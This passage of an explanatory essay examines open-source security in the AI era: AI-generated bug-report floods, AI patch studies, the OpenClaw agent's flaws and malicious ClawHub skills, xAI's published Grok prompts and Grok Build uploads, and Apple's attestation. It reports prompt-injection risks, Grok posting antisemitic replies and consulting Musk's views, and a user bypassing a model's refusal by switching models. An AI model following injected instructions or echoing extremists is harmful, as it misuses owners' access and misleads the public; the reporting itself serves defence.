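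Smaller projects had the same experience. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, the maintainer of the file-copying program rclone, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to take two or three days to assign a CVE number, the label that identifies a flaw in the public list, but was taking three or four weeks by then.

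Anthropic has added to this load. Its outside reviewers could not keep up, so in October 2026 it began letting projects request a scan and check the results themselves. By then, according to Poireault, it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Curl received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 that Stenberg assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a decision, according to VulnCheck. That rate is much worse than 94.2%, though it comes from one project that people had already searched heavily. In late October, Cornelißen adds, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

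In May Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers working separately ran the same AI tools, so the list kept receiving duplicate reports. This weakens one of Raymond's reasons for wanting many people to examine a program, that different people bring different tools. Cal.com, by contrast, complained that every AI product found different flaws.

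The two complaints have different consequences for security. If everyone's AI finds the same flaws, Discourse's strategy works, because a project that scans its code and fixes the flaws before each release leaves attackers little to find. If the tools find different flaws, an attacker may still find one that the defenders' tools missed. Both are probably true to some extent, with the tools finding the same obvious flaws but differing on the rest.

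### Checked reports and suggested fixes

One response is to send maintainers fewer and better reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 describes the steps in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix, spending an average of about two days on each project.

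By 15 November the six projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. The maintainers of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said they normally needed 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report before starting a repair. At that rate, OpenSSL's 70 messages a month would take 35 to 70 hours to read.

Microsoft used the same tool on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the kernel's developers accepted 38 fixes into its code. The security company Trail of Bits runs a similar programme on a larger scale. Its engineers bring open projects patches as well as bug reports (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026), and a later tally covers 70 codebases.

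| Programme | Flaws reported | Fixes made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scans of open projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits, Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot (商傳媒) | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft on the Linux kernel (Zhang) | 59 | 38 | 64% |

The programmes that did more checking for each report got a larger share of their flaws fixed, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic counts released fixes, while Trail of Bits and Microsoft's kernel team count merged ones. The pilot's six projects all came from a list of projects that GitHub already funds, so they probably had more time to respond than most. The careful programmes were also small. At the pilot's pace of two days per project, checking the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws would take about 1,360 days of work.

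### How often AI-written patches work

If AI could also write the repairs, maintainers would have less to do. 1Password, a company that makes a password manager, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six recent vulnerabilities in open software, each of which needed changes in several places (*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 2026). Each model made 540 attempts to repair each flaw, using nine versions of the instructions, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model had apparently looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080.

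- 26.0% removed the vulnerability and did no other damage.
- 20.1% removed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

With correct guidance, the share of clean fixes rose only to 31%, and with wrong guidance it fell to 15%. More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were fragile, because they blocked a known route to the flaw but left the flaw in the code. Most of the failures were incomplete repairs. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, fewer than 5% of the patches introduced a new security problem.

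These rates are probably lower than a well-organised team would get. The researchers deliberately chose difficult flaws. One of them, Keith Hoodlet, said in an interview (*Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers, 2026) that they also chose flaws less than two months old, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. They kept the tools' default settings and limited the cost of each attempt, and 1Password later acknowledged critics' objection that these choices may have held the models back. Anthropic responded to the study by saying that an AI-written patch should be tested by running the program, and that an expert should make the final decision.

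Discourse already does part of this by requiring its agents to demonstrate a flaw with a test. But such a test only shows that a patch blocks one way of reaching the flaw, so the fragile patches would pass it. Generating and validating a patch cost less than $3 in the study, so most of the expense is the expert's time, which open projects are short of.

### Triage and embargoes

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that maintainers should change how they treat outside reports. Maintainers used to owe researchers a prompt answer because researchers offered knowledge of a flaw and silence about it until a fix was ready, both of which were scarce. Now maintainers and attackers can run the same models as researchers. The hard part is triage, deciding which suspected flaws are real, and Valsorda thinks a stranger's report helps with this no more than a model's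 raw output does.

The pilot at GitHub and Microsoft suggests that outsiders can help with triage if maintainers have reason to trust them, an exception that Valsorda allows. It also suggests that projects lack the capacity to fix flaws as well as to triage reports. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, told its organisers that the real difficulty was fixing flaws, which depends on the maintainers' limited time. Anthropic's dashboard is consistent with this. Projects had responded to 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws, so at least 3,000 reports had an answer but no fix, though some of those answers will have been rejections.

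Attackers have less trouble with triage than maintainers do, though Valsorda expects them to have the same trouble. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can ignore any candidate that looks unpromising, while a maintainer who ignores a report may miss a serious flaw.

The silence that Valsorda mentions is called an embargo, in which people who know about a flaw agree to say nothing until a fix is available, so that attackers don't learn of it first. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, believes that AI has made this practice unworkable for open projects. Developers usually discuss a patch in public for a few days and release it within a week or two. Willison reports that after one such patch appeared, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving probes for that type of flaw "within about ten minutes". Madhavapeddy then showed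 that an AI agent could find a flaw from a slight hint. When Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his remedy as faster patches and releases.

The probes came to a single website, and their timing does not prove that an AI read the patch. The demonstration is stronger evidence, because anyone with a capable model can repeat it. Long embargoes can also fail through ordinary leaks. Researchers at the security company Wiz used AI to find a serious flaw in the programming language PHP and reported it on 24 August 2026. According to the timeline reproduced in Willison (2026), PHP's developers acknowledged the report four weeks later and released a fix on 21 October. Somebody had leaked the information, and attack code was circulating the night before the release.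 AI played no known part in the leak, but an eight-week embargo leaves many opportunities for one.

Having to fix flaws in public is a disadvantage of open code, and Cal.com could have emphasized it more. A company that runs closed software on its own servers can install a fix before anyone outside knows about the flaw, whereas an open project often has to publish the fix before its users have it. In the pilot, only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release by mid-November. Zorz notes a further delay for software built from many open components, since each component may have to release its own update in turn.

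### Which conditions AI reviewers ease and which they strain

AI reviewers help most with the second of the five conditions, that someone able to find flaws looks for them. Heartbleed lasted for two years because too few people read OpenSSL's code, and a company can now have AI read its whole codebase for $50. Somebody still has to choose a project and run the scan, though, and the large programmes have concentrated on widely used software. AI also affects the first condition, because it makes flaws visible in more kinds of material. If models can analyse compiled programs and running services as well as Discourse believes, keeping source code secret offers less protection, but that gives no one a new reason to publish it.

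The third condition, that findings get fixed, is the hardest to meet. When few people read the code, the rate at which they found flaws limited how fast a project could fall behind on repairs. Now reports arrive faster than volunteers can read them, and AI-written patches give them more to check.

The fourth condition, that defenders gain more than attackers, now depends on how quickly flaws are fixed. Discourse can scan its code before each release and put a fix on every site it hosts within hours, so an attacker who runs the same scan later should find few flaws on those sites. Sites whose owners run their own copies and update slowly remain exposed. Cal.com also runs its own service and could have done the same. Closing the code may have delayed attackers, but Cal.com has published no figures on flaws or break-ins that would show by how much.

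A volunteer-run library with dozens of unread reports is in a worse position than either company, because attackers can search the same code with the same tools while the reports wait. Closing the source would help very little, since copies are already widespread and other software is built from them. The library needs people who can check reports and write fixes.

AI does nothing for the fifth condition. A model can read every line of Cal.diy without learning what runs on Cal.com's servers.

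## OpenClaw, an AI agent used widely before it was audited

Most of the open programs in which AI has found old flaws had been public for years, but OpenClaw became one of the most popular projects on GitHub about two months after it was made public, when hardly anyone had checked its code. It is an open-source AI assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A language model, which may run on the user's machine or on a company's servers, chooses what to do, and OpenClaw does it by running commands, changing files, controlling a web browser or sending messages.

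A flaw in such a program can be unusually damaging. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that every part of OpenClaw runs with the full privileges of the person who started it, and that no internal barrier stops a fault in one part from affecting the others. Even when the model correctly refuses a dangerous request, the refusal gives no protection if the surrounding code drops it.

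Users can add abilities called skills. A skill is a folder whose main file contains instructions in ordinary language, for example on how to look up share prices. OpenClaw adds these instructions to the text that the model reads at the start of a session, and the model cannot tell them from the owner's instructions. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found that nothing separated a skill from the agent's other powers, and that OpenClaw did not check skills for tampering before installing them. Most skills come from ClawHub, a public registry that at first required no review of submissions.

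### From weekend project to mass use

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the program on 24 November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later. Within four days of the second renaming, 60,000 people had starred (bookmarked) the project on GitHub. By 3 March it had more stars than any other software project on the site, and by late April over 360,000. The number of contributors rose from one to more than 1,800. During this early growth, the project had no steering committee or security response team.

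OpenClaw's first serious security fixes came in the same week as its surge in users. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page take over the agent of anyone who visited it. Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the flaw, and OpenClaw released a patch in late January. The university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks, but anyone still running an earlier version was vulnerable.

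OpenClaw then began publishing security advisories in large numbers. By mid-February it had 200,000 stars and 73 advisories. The credits suggest that many people were searching for flaws separately, although Suwansathit and colleagues call the 73 advisories a coordinated audit. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort checked who had reported each flaw. AISLE, a security company that Fort co-founded, had found 15 with its AI system, the next most active reporter had found nine, and 31 of the credits went to people outside the top six. Fort, who had a product to promote, wrote that millions of people were running OpenClaw while "very few have actually been auditing it".

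Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI, which would support a new foundation to run the project, according to SecurityWeek. Another 150 advisories followed between 17 and 28 February, while the developers were still merging patches for the earlier ones. By 15 April there were 247 more.

Trail of Bits later carried out a professional audit of OpenClaw through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. Its engineers used AI to search the code and checked the results themselves. They confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). OpenClaw had fixed all the flaws it could act on by the time it announced the results in September, almost eight months after the project became famous.

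### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted all 470 advisories published between 31 January and 15 April according to which part of the system had the flaw, and read some of the patches to work out the causes.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 | 26% |
| Adapters that receive messages from chat apps | 119 | 25% |
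| Filter that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16% |
| Tools for handling files, browsing and running commands | 69 | 15% |
| Sandbox, a closed-off area for risky operations | 39 | 8% |
| Installation of skills and plugins | 28 | 6% |
| Text that reaches the model | 11 | 2% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1% |

More than half of the flaws were in the gateway and the chat adapters, which control whose instructions OpenClaw follows. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute this to the way the project grew, with a separate adapter for each of 15 messaging platforms and separate code in each adapter for checking whether a sender had permission. One shared identity check would have prevented 13 of the early advisories, in which the adapter recognised people by a name they could change, although every platform also provided a permanent identifier.

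The command filter had a similar weakness. It checked a command's text, but a command's effect depends on how the operating system interprets it, and reporters found many ways to exploit that gap. The sandbox relied on the default settings of the software underneath it instead of enforcing its own limits.

These were visible mistakes. The project's tests for Telegram confirmed that a person could get access by username, and the fix reversed the test so that it now confirms that they can't. As with Heartbleed, the flaw was in code anyone could read, but before February nobody seems to have read the code or the test with an attacker in mind.

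The danger from text that reaches the model is probably greater than the 11 advisories about it suggest. An attacker who hides instructions in a message or a log can lead the model to misuse powers it legitimately has, and a permission check would treat the resulting request as ordinary. Because OpenClaw's code is public, reviewers can see which outside text reaches the model, but they can't tell from the code how readily the model will follow instructions in that text.

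Zhang and colleagues collected the 602 advisories published by 15 May and kept the 446 that they could use to study the source code. They wrote rules for two common code-scanning tools based on the 229 earlier advisories, then tested them on the other 217. The tools detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws with their usual security rules, and 66.8% and 75.1% with the new ones. The new rules' detection rates were within four percentage points of those on the earlier flaws, so the later flaws were mostly of the same kinds. This fits Suwansathit and colleagues' view that the OpenClaw project was fixing one place at a time while the same faulty assumption remained elsewhere. The new rules also produced many false alarms on current code, which someone would have to sort by hand.

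*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that by 23 September OpenClaw accounted for 629 of that year's 10,492 advisories in GitHub's reviewed database, more than any other project. The database gained fewer than 3,700 advisories across all projects in each of the previous three years.

Even these totals leave out most of what people reported. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder writes that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Many described the agent doing what its owner had installed it to do, such as running commands. The maintainers, short of time like those of other open projects, wrote down which behaviour they would treat as a flaw so that they could reject such reports faster.

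That definition affects every count. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, so when an owner lets other people use the agent and one of them abuses its powers, the project doesn't call this a vulnerability. Steinberger applied the same reasoning to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents. He objected that the researchers had switched off the safeguards and given the agents broad access. A maintainer needs some such boundary, but losing files is just as bad for a user when the cause doesn't count as a vulnerability.

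### Skills on ClawHub

The advisories mostly concern mistakes by OpenClaw's own developers, but attackers could also publish their own skills on ClawHub. In early February, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then listed there and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. An OpenClaw agent did much of the searching, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

A single campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills. Its skills looked professional, but their instructions told the user to install an extra program first, and on a Mac that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The program was on another website, so a scan of the files on ClawHub would not have included it. By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 in the registry. The malicious share had fallen to about 8%, but the number had more than doubled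 in roughly two weeks.

Other companies' figures differ because they examined different skills and looked for different things. Bitdefender estimated, according to Unit 42, that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. TechInformed reports that Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed passwords or similar secrets, a mistake a careless author can make without meaning harm.

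In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) followed the registry for longer. They copied it on 20 March, 22 June and 14 July, and had to reconstruct part of the March copy. Between March and June, the number of listed skills rose 95%, from 33,399 to 65,175. By June, people had downloaded skills about 62 million times, and the typical skill had 515 downloads.

Feedback did not keep pace. In June, 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% had a comment. Yet 85% of the skills that could be read contained text suggesting that they used sensitive powers, most often running commands or connecting to the internet. That figure comes from an automatic search for words and patterns, so it shows how many skills might be worth reviewing but does not measure how many are harmful.

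Xiong and Zhang found that none of the features they tested, including stars and downloads, consistently predicted which skills would still be listed in July. Among skills that dated from before the March copy, those with more downloads were less likely to remain. The study doesn't establish why skills disappeared, but users had no good reason to treat a high download count as a sign that others had vetted a skill. The registry also became harder to study during the research, because ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments and the public archive of skill files went offline.

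### What a clean scan is worth

With so few human reviewers, users had to rely on automatic scanners. OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many security tools, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. OpenClaw's maintainers warned that this was "not a silver bullet". By June, most listings also had results from an AI model and from a static-analysis tool, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the skill.

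The three scanners often disagreed. Of the 61,990 skills that all three judged, at least one flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. To find out which was right, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, and only 276 did. Two security specialists reviewed a sample of 180 without seeing the scanners' results, discussed their disagreements and decided that 69 deserved a flag. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person ought to review, which is a much broader category than malware.

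The scanners' sensitivity, the share of skills deserving a flag that they flagged, ranged from 21.67% for static analysis to 61.06% for the AI model. At these rates, the static-analysis tool would miss about 78 of every 100 skills that the specialists would flag, and the AI model would miss about 39.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Share of its flags that the specialists shared | Share of skills it passed that the specialists would flag |
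|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 61% | 67% | 23% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 36% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% | 34% |

The last column, which follows from the study's other figures, matters most to somebody about to install a skill. The same figures imply that the specialists would have flagged about 39% of the 276 skills, so a user picking one at random had about a 39% chance of getting a skill with a real concern. The chance was still 36% after a clean result from VirusTotal. It was 24% after clean results from all three scanners, no better than after a clean result from the AI model alone.

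These numbers come from a small group of skills that had not changed since March, so they may not hold for the whole registry. They show that a clean result from these scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe, but they do not mean that a quarter of the skills that pass every scan are malicious. An attacker who tests a skill against the scanners before publishing it will evade them more often than average, and Trail of Bits reports that it bypassed ClawHub's detector. False alarms also take time to resolve. In one month ClawHub's team closed about 460 appeals from authors whose skills the automatic system had wrongly called suspicious.

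### Review that worked, and came late

Steinberger thinks that "being open is why we got safer quickly", and a good deal of evidence supports him. Strangers with no contract or permission found and reported hundreds of real flaws within weeks, and the project fixed them. NVIDIA contributed engineers, and Tencent contributed full-time maintainers. Zhang and colleagues could write better scanning rules only because the faulty code and the advisories were public, and developers of other agents can learn from both.

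The best evidence that the code improved is the change in severity. In Fort's February tally, about two-thirds of the credits were for flaws rated high or critical, but only two of the 24 flaws in the audit that ended in September were. The size of the improvement is uncertain because different people assigned the ratings and the auditors may have concentrated on different parts of the system. Steinberger also points out that fewer reports were coming in by the end of April. That is weaker evidence, because people opened fewer issues of every kind on OpenClaw's GitHub page after March, so the drop may reflect fewer people looking for flaws.

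The objection is that people had already installed OpenClaw before it was audited. Fort cites researchers who found more than 42,000 copies reachable from the internet, 93% of them open to attack through their default settings. Easy installation and control by chat message were part of the appeal, so many owners were not programmers and could hardly have reviewed the code themselves. Users also seldom discussed security. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 posts from January to July on Reddit forums about OpenClaw and similar tools, and found 162 that described a concrete security concern, fewer than one in 150. GitHub stars only record interest, but OpenClaw's hundreds of thousands of stars may have led newcomers to think somebody had checked the program.

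Public review repaired OpenClaw's code effectively, but it did little for people who used the program in its first weeks. Attackers could also learn from each advisory what was wrong with copies that nobody had updated. How much harm the code flaws did is unclear, because counts of advisories don't record attacks. The danger on ClawHub was clear, since the malicious skills were themselves attacks, and people downloaded them even though their text was public.

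It would be unfair to blame publication for the delay, since a closed product can also become popular before anyone has audited it, and no audit would have fitted into the four days in which OpenClaw gained its first 60,000 stars. But only the maintainers could change how much the unreviewed program was able to do by default, and everyone could see what they chose. They tightened some of these settings, which meant losing features that users liked. When version 2.0 appeared in August, however, its new sandbox for untrusted code was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register. The same version let several people share one agent, although the project advised having one trusted person for each.

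None of this shows whether an open agent is safer than a closed one, and counts of reported flaws can't settle that, just as they couldn't for Firefox and Internet Explorer. Trail of Bits also audited Comet, Perplexity's browser with an AI assistant, and found four ways a malicious web page could extract a user's private email. But that audit focused on attacks through the text the model reads, so its four findings aren't comparable to the 24 in OpenClaw.

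A useful comparison would use open and closed agents with similar powers, ages and numbers of users. The same auditors would spend equal time on each agent, with confidential access to the closed agents' source code, and would use one definition of a flaw and one severity scale. The comparison would also need to measure how long each flaw stayed in the copies people were running, which depends on who installs the updates, and the number of successful attacks per user, including attacks through add-ons. For a closed agent, only the company may know how many attacks succeeded.

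## Whether the published version is the one that runs, at xAI and Apple

Anyone who doubted that a copy of OpenClaw matched the public code could build a new one from source, but users of an online chatbot can't do this because it runs on the company's machines. xAI and Apple have each published parts of an AI service to win trust. Elon Musk's xAI posted the system prompts of its chatbot Grok and asked the public to accept that these were the ones in use. Apple published the software of its AI servers and gave its customers' devices a way to check that a server is running that software.

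### xAI's promise to publish its prompts

Grok answers questions on its own website and replies to posts on X. On 14 May 2025 it began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about a photo of a dog or a baseball player. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company had made a similar claim in February, when a prompt change stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation.

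xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes, promised to post the prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. xAI also promised extra checks on its own employees and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* called the publication "genuinely interesting", because a prompt can contain political or commercial instructions that users never see. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, was less sure. She thought it could be a positive step or "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". She also wanted companies to disclose changes they make to a model after its main training, and to keep records that let others audit its answers. xAI's promise covered neither.

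Tests in April had already given people a reason to ask xAI to publish more than its prompts. Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted the probabilities of its answers. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to be open about such controls too.

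### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

At first the repository worked as xAI had said it would. In early July xAI told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and allowed it to make "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Outsiders noticed, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints on the morning of 8 July. That day Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused its replies in the evening. The Decoder reported that xAI then removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt. Anyone following the public history would have concluded that this line had caused the posts.

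Three days later xAI gave a different cause. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added old instructions to the model's input. xAI said it had experimented with the instructions and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremists. The update was live for 16 hours.

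In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of the published prompts and found that the line about offending people had never been there. So the text that xAI says caused the damage was missing from the record it had set up two months earlier to expose such changes.

Outsiders can check only the timing in xAI's account. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. Pacific time ends at 6 p.m. the next day in New York, around when PolitiFact recorded Grok disowning its earlier posts. For the rest, they have only the company's word, and its explanations differed. Grok's account blamed "an earlier model iteration", and Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", before the company blamed the old instructions. If the last explanation is right, people who read the repository blamed the wrong line, and they could not have used the repository to show that this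 explanation was wrong or incomplete.

The form of the files makes this kind of gap likely. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes them as templates, texts with blanks that another program fills in before anything reaches the model. Readers can see the template but not the program, so they can't tell what else the program adds.

### What a reader of the prompts could verify

The published prompts still made useful research possible. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters ran Grok with prompts from different dates, through xAI's paid interface for programmers, and asked it 41 political questions written by a research group at the University of Chicago. When asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it said that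 the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

The reporters also tested a business version without these instructions and found it much more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant, and outsiders could hardly have made the comparison without xAI's cooperation. But the comparison covers only the published prompts. A reconstruction of Grok as it was on 8 July would omit the line xAI later blamed, because that line was never in the repository.

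Readers could also see xAI fix problems. On 15 July the company announced that Grok 4, its newest model, had been searching for Musk's views before giving an opinion. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, found the fix on GitHub, a new line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". The public prompt had never told Grok to consult Musk, so nobody could have found the behavior by reading the prompt. It probably came from the model's training. People discovered it by reading the reasoning that Grok displayed while it worked.

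Another possible check is to ask the chatbot for its prompt and compare the reply with the repository, but this is unreliable because a model can leave things out or make them up. In July a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, had refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this as a retreat from openness, then thought it might be a display fault, and then added that the model might have found the ordinary version's prompt by searching the web, but he couldn't tell which explanation was right.

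Readers of the repository could verify what xAI had posted and when, and could test how a Grok model responds to that text, but they could not verify that the same text was in use on X without additions, or that the model behind it was the same as the week before.

### The repository since then

Willison recommended that xAI make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, since its manual process was "clearly not adequate". Automation would prevent forgotten updates, but xAI would still control it, so outsiders would still have to trust the company.

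The updates later stopped for months. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, dates the last one to December 2025. It lists prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X, and a feature that explains posts, plus text that xAI adds for programmers who use its models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had listed the same five in November. By July 2026 xAI was using a newer model, Grok 4.5, in its coding tool. Readers could not tell whether the new models were running on old prompts or the repository was out of date.

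Two sources still describe the repository as regularly updated. The 2026 index says that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts, a few lines above the December date. SourcePulse calls the repository "actively updated" on a page that lists the last change as six months old.

Most of xAI's competitors publish less. Of the nine companies in the index, only xAI and Anthropic disclose the prompts of their deployed systems. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps a log of changes. It leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and its disclosure doesn't cover programmers' access to the model.

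xAI used publication to regain trust again in July 2026, after SpaceX had absorbed the company. This time it published source code. Grok Build is a program that developers install to have Grok write software for them. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had advertised that "nothing from your codebase" went to its servers during a session. cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, tested the program by recording the traffic leaving a computer. The pseudonymous researcher put a file with a unique marker in a project, told Grok to reply "OK" without opening any files, and captured what it sent. The capture contained the entire project with its history, including the marker. In a test on 12 gigabytes of random files, at least 5.1 gigabytes went to storage, while the model itself received only 192 kilobytes.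 Turning off the setting called "Improve the model" made no difference.

The next day the uploads stopped, though the installed program had not changed. xAI had turned them off by changing a setting on its own server (The Hacker News, 2026). It then released the program's source code, 844,530 lines in a single commit with no earlier history. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found that the old upload code was still there but disabled by a function that always returns an error.

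Publishing this code was more useful than publishing the prompts, because a developer can compile it and run the result. But the researcher found the uploads by measuring traffic, without the source. Someone reviewing the source might have found the upload code too, but could not have learned from it how xAI would set the switch on its server from one day to the next. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that xAI also promised to delete the data it had collected, but outsiders cannot confirm whether it did.

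### Thompson's compiler attack and reproducible builds

Even on a user's own computer, reading the source is not enough to know what a program does. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A computer runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. Thompson described how an attacker could corrupt the compiler:

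1. The attacker adds code that recognises Unix's login program and, while compiling it, inserts a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
2. The attacker adds more code, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions whenever someone compiles a new version of the compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and deletes both additions from the source.

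The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, so reviewers can read all of it and find nothing. But every compiler or login program built with the corrupted compiler is also corrupted.

Reproducible builds deal with part of this problem. Compiling the same source twice usually gives slightly different files, because the tools record things like the time and the order in which they read the files. A project that removes these differences gets an identical file whenever it uses the same source and tools. Outsiders can then compile the program and compare their result with the official one. If the files match, nobody added anything on the official build machine. But the source itself may have been tampered with, and anyone who had rebuilt XZ Utils from its altered release package could have got a perfect match.

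Reproducible builds also don't catch Thompson's attack if everybody uses the same corrupted compiler. David Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a test for this case called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler. This produces a compiler that differs from the suspect one as a file but should behave the same way, so the tester uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted, the final file is identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to pass the test.

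All these checks require a copy of the finished program, which the user of an online service doesn't have.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple's answer is remote attestation, a cryptographic proof, rooted in hardware, of which software a distant machine is running. It is part of the system that Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple promises that nobody except the user can see the data in such a request, and that this includes Apple's own staff. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, distinguishes a promise about how a service handles data from technical limits on what the service can do. Apple tried to build the second kind of assurance, in these steps:

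1. Apple compiles the server software into an image, a package with everything the server will run, and calculates its fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if anybody alters even one character of the image.
2. Apple enters the fingerprint in a public log and makes the image available to researchers.
3. When a server starts, a security chip called the Secure Enclave checks the software before it runs. The chip also holds a secret key that is not supposed to leave it.
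4. The server sends the user's device an attestation, a signed statement that contains the fingerprint of its software and a key for encrypting messages to it.
5. The device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If either check fails, the device sends nothing. If both succeed, it encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.

xAI's repository lacks the refusal in the last step. An unlogged change to Grok's prompt had no automatic consequence, whereas an unlogged change to Apple's server software should cut the server off from every user. This would be a real obstacle to the kind of rogue employee whom xAI blamed in February and May 2025. Anyone who altered a server would have to record the new version publicly or have every device reject it.

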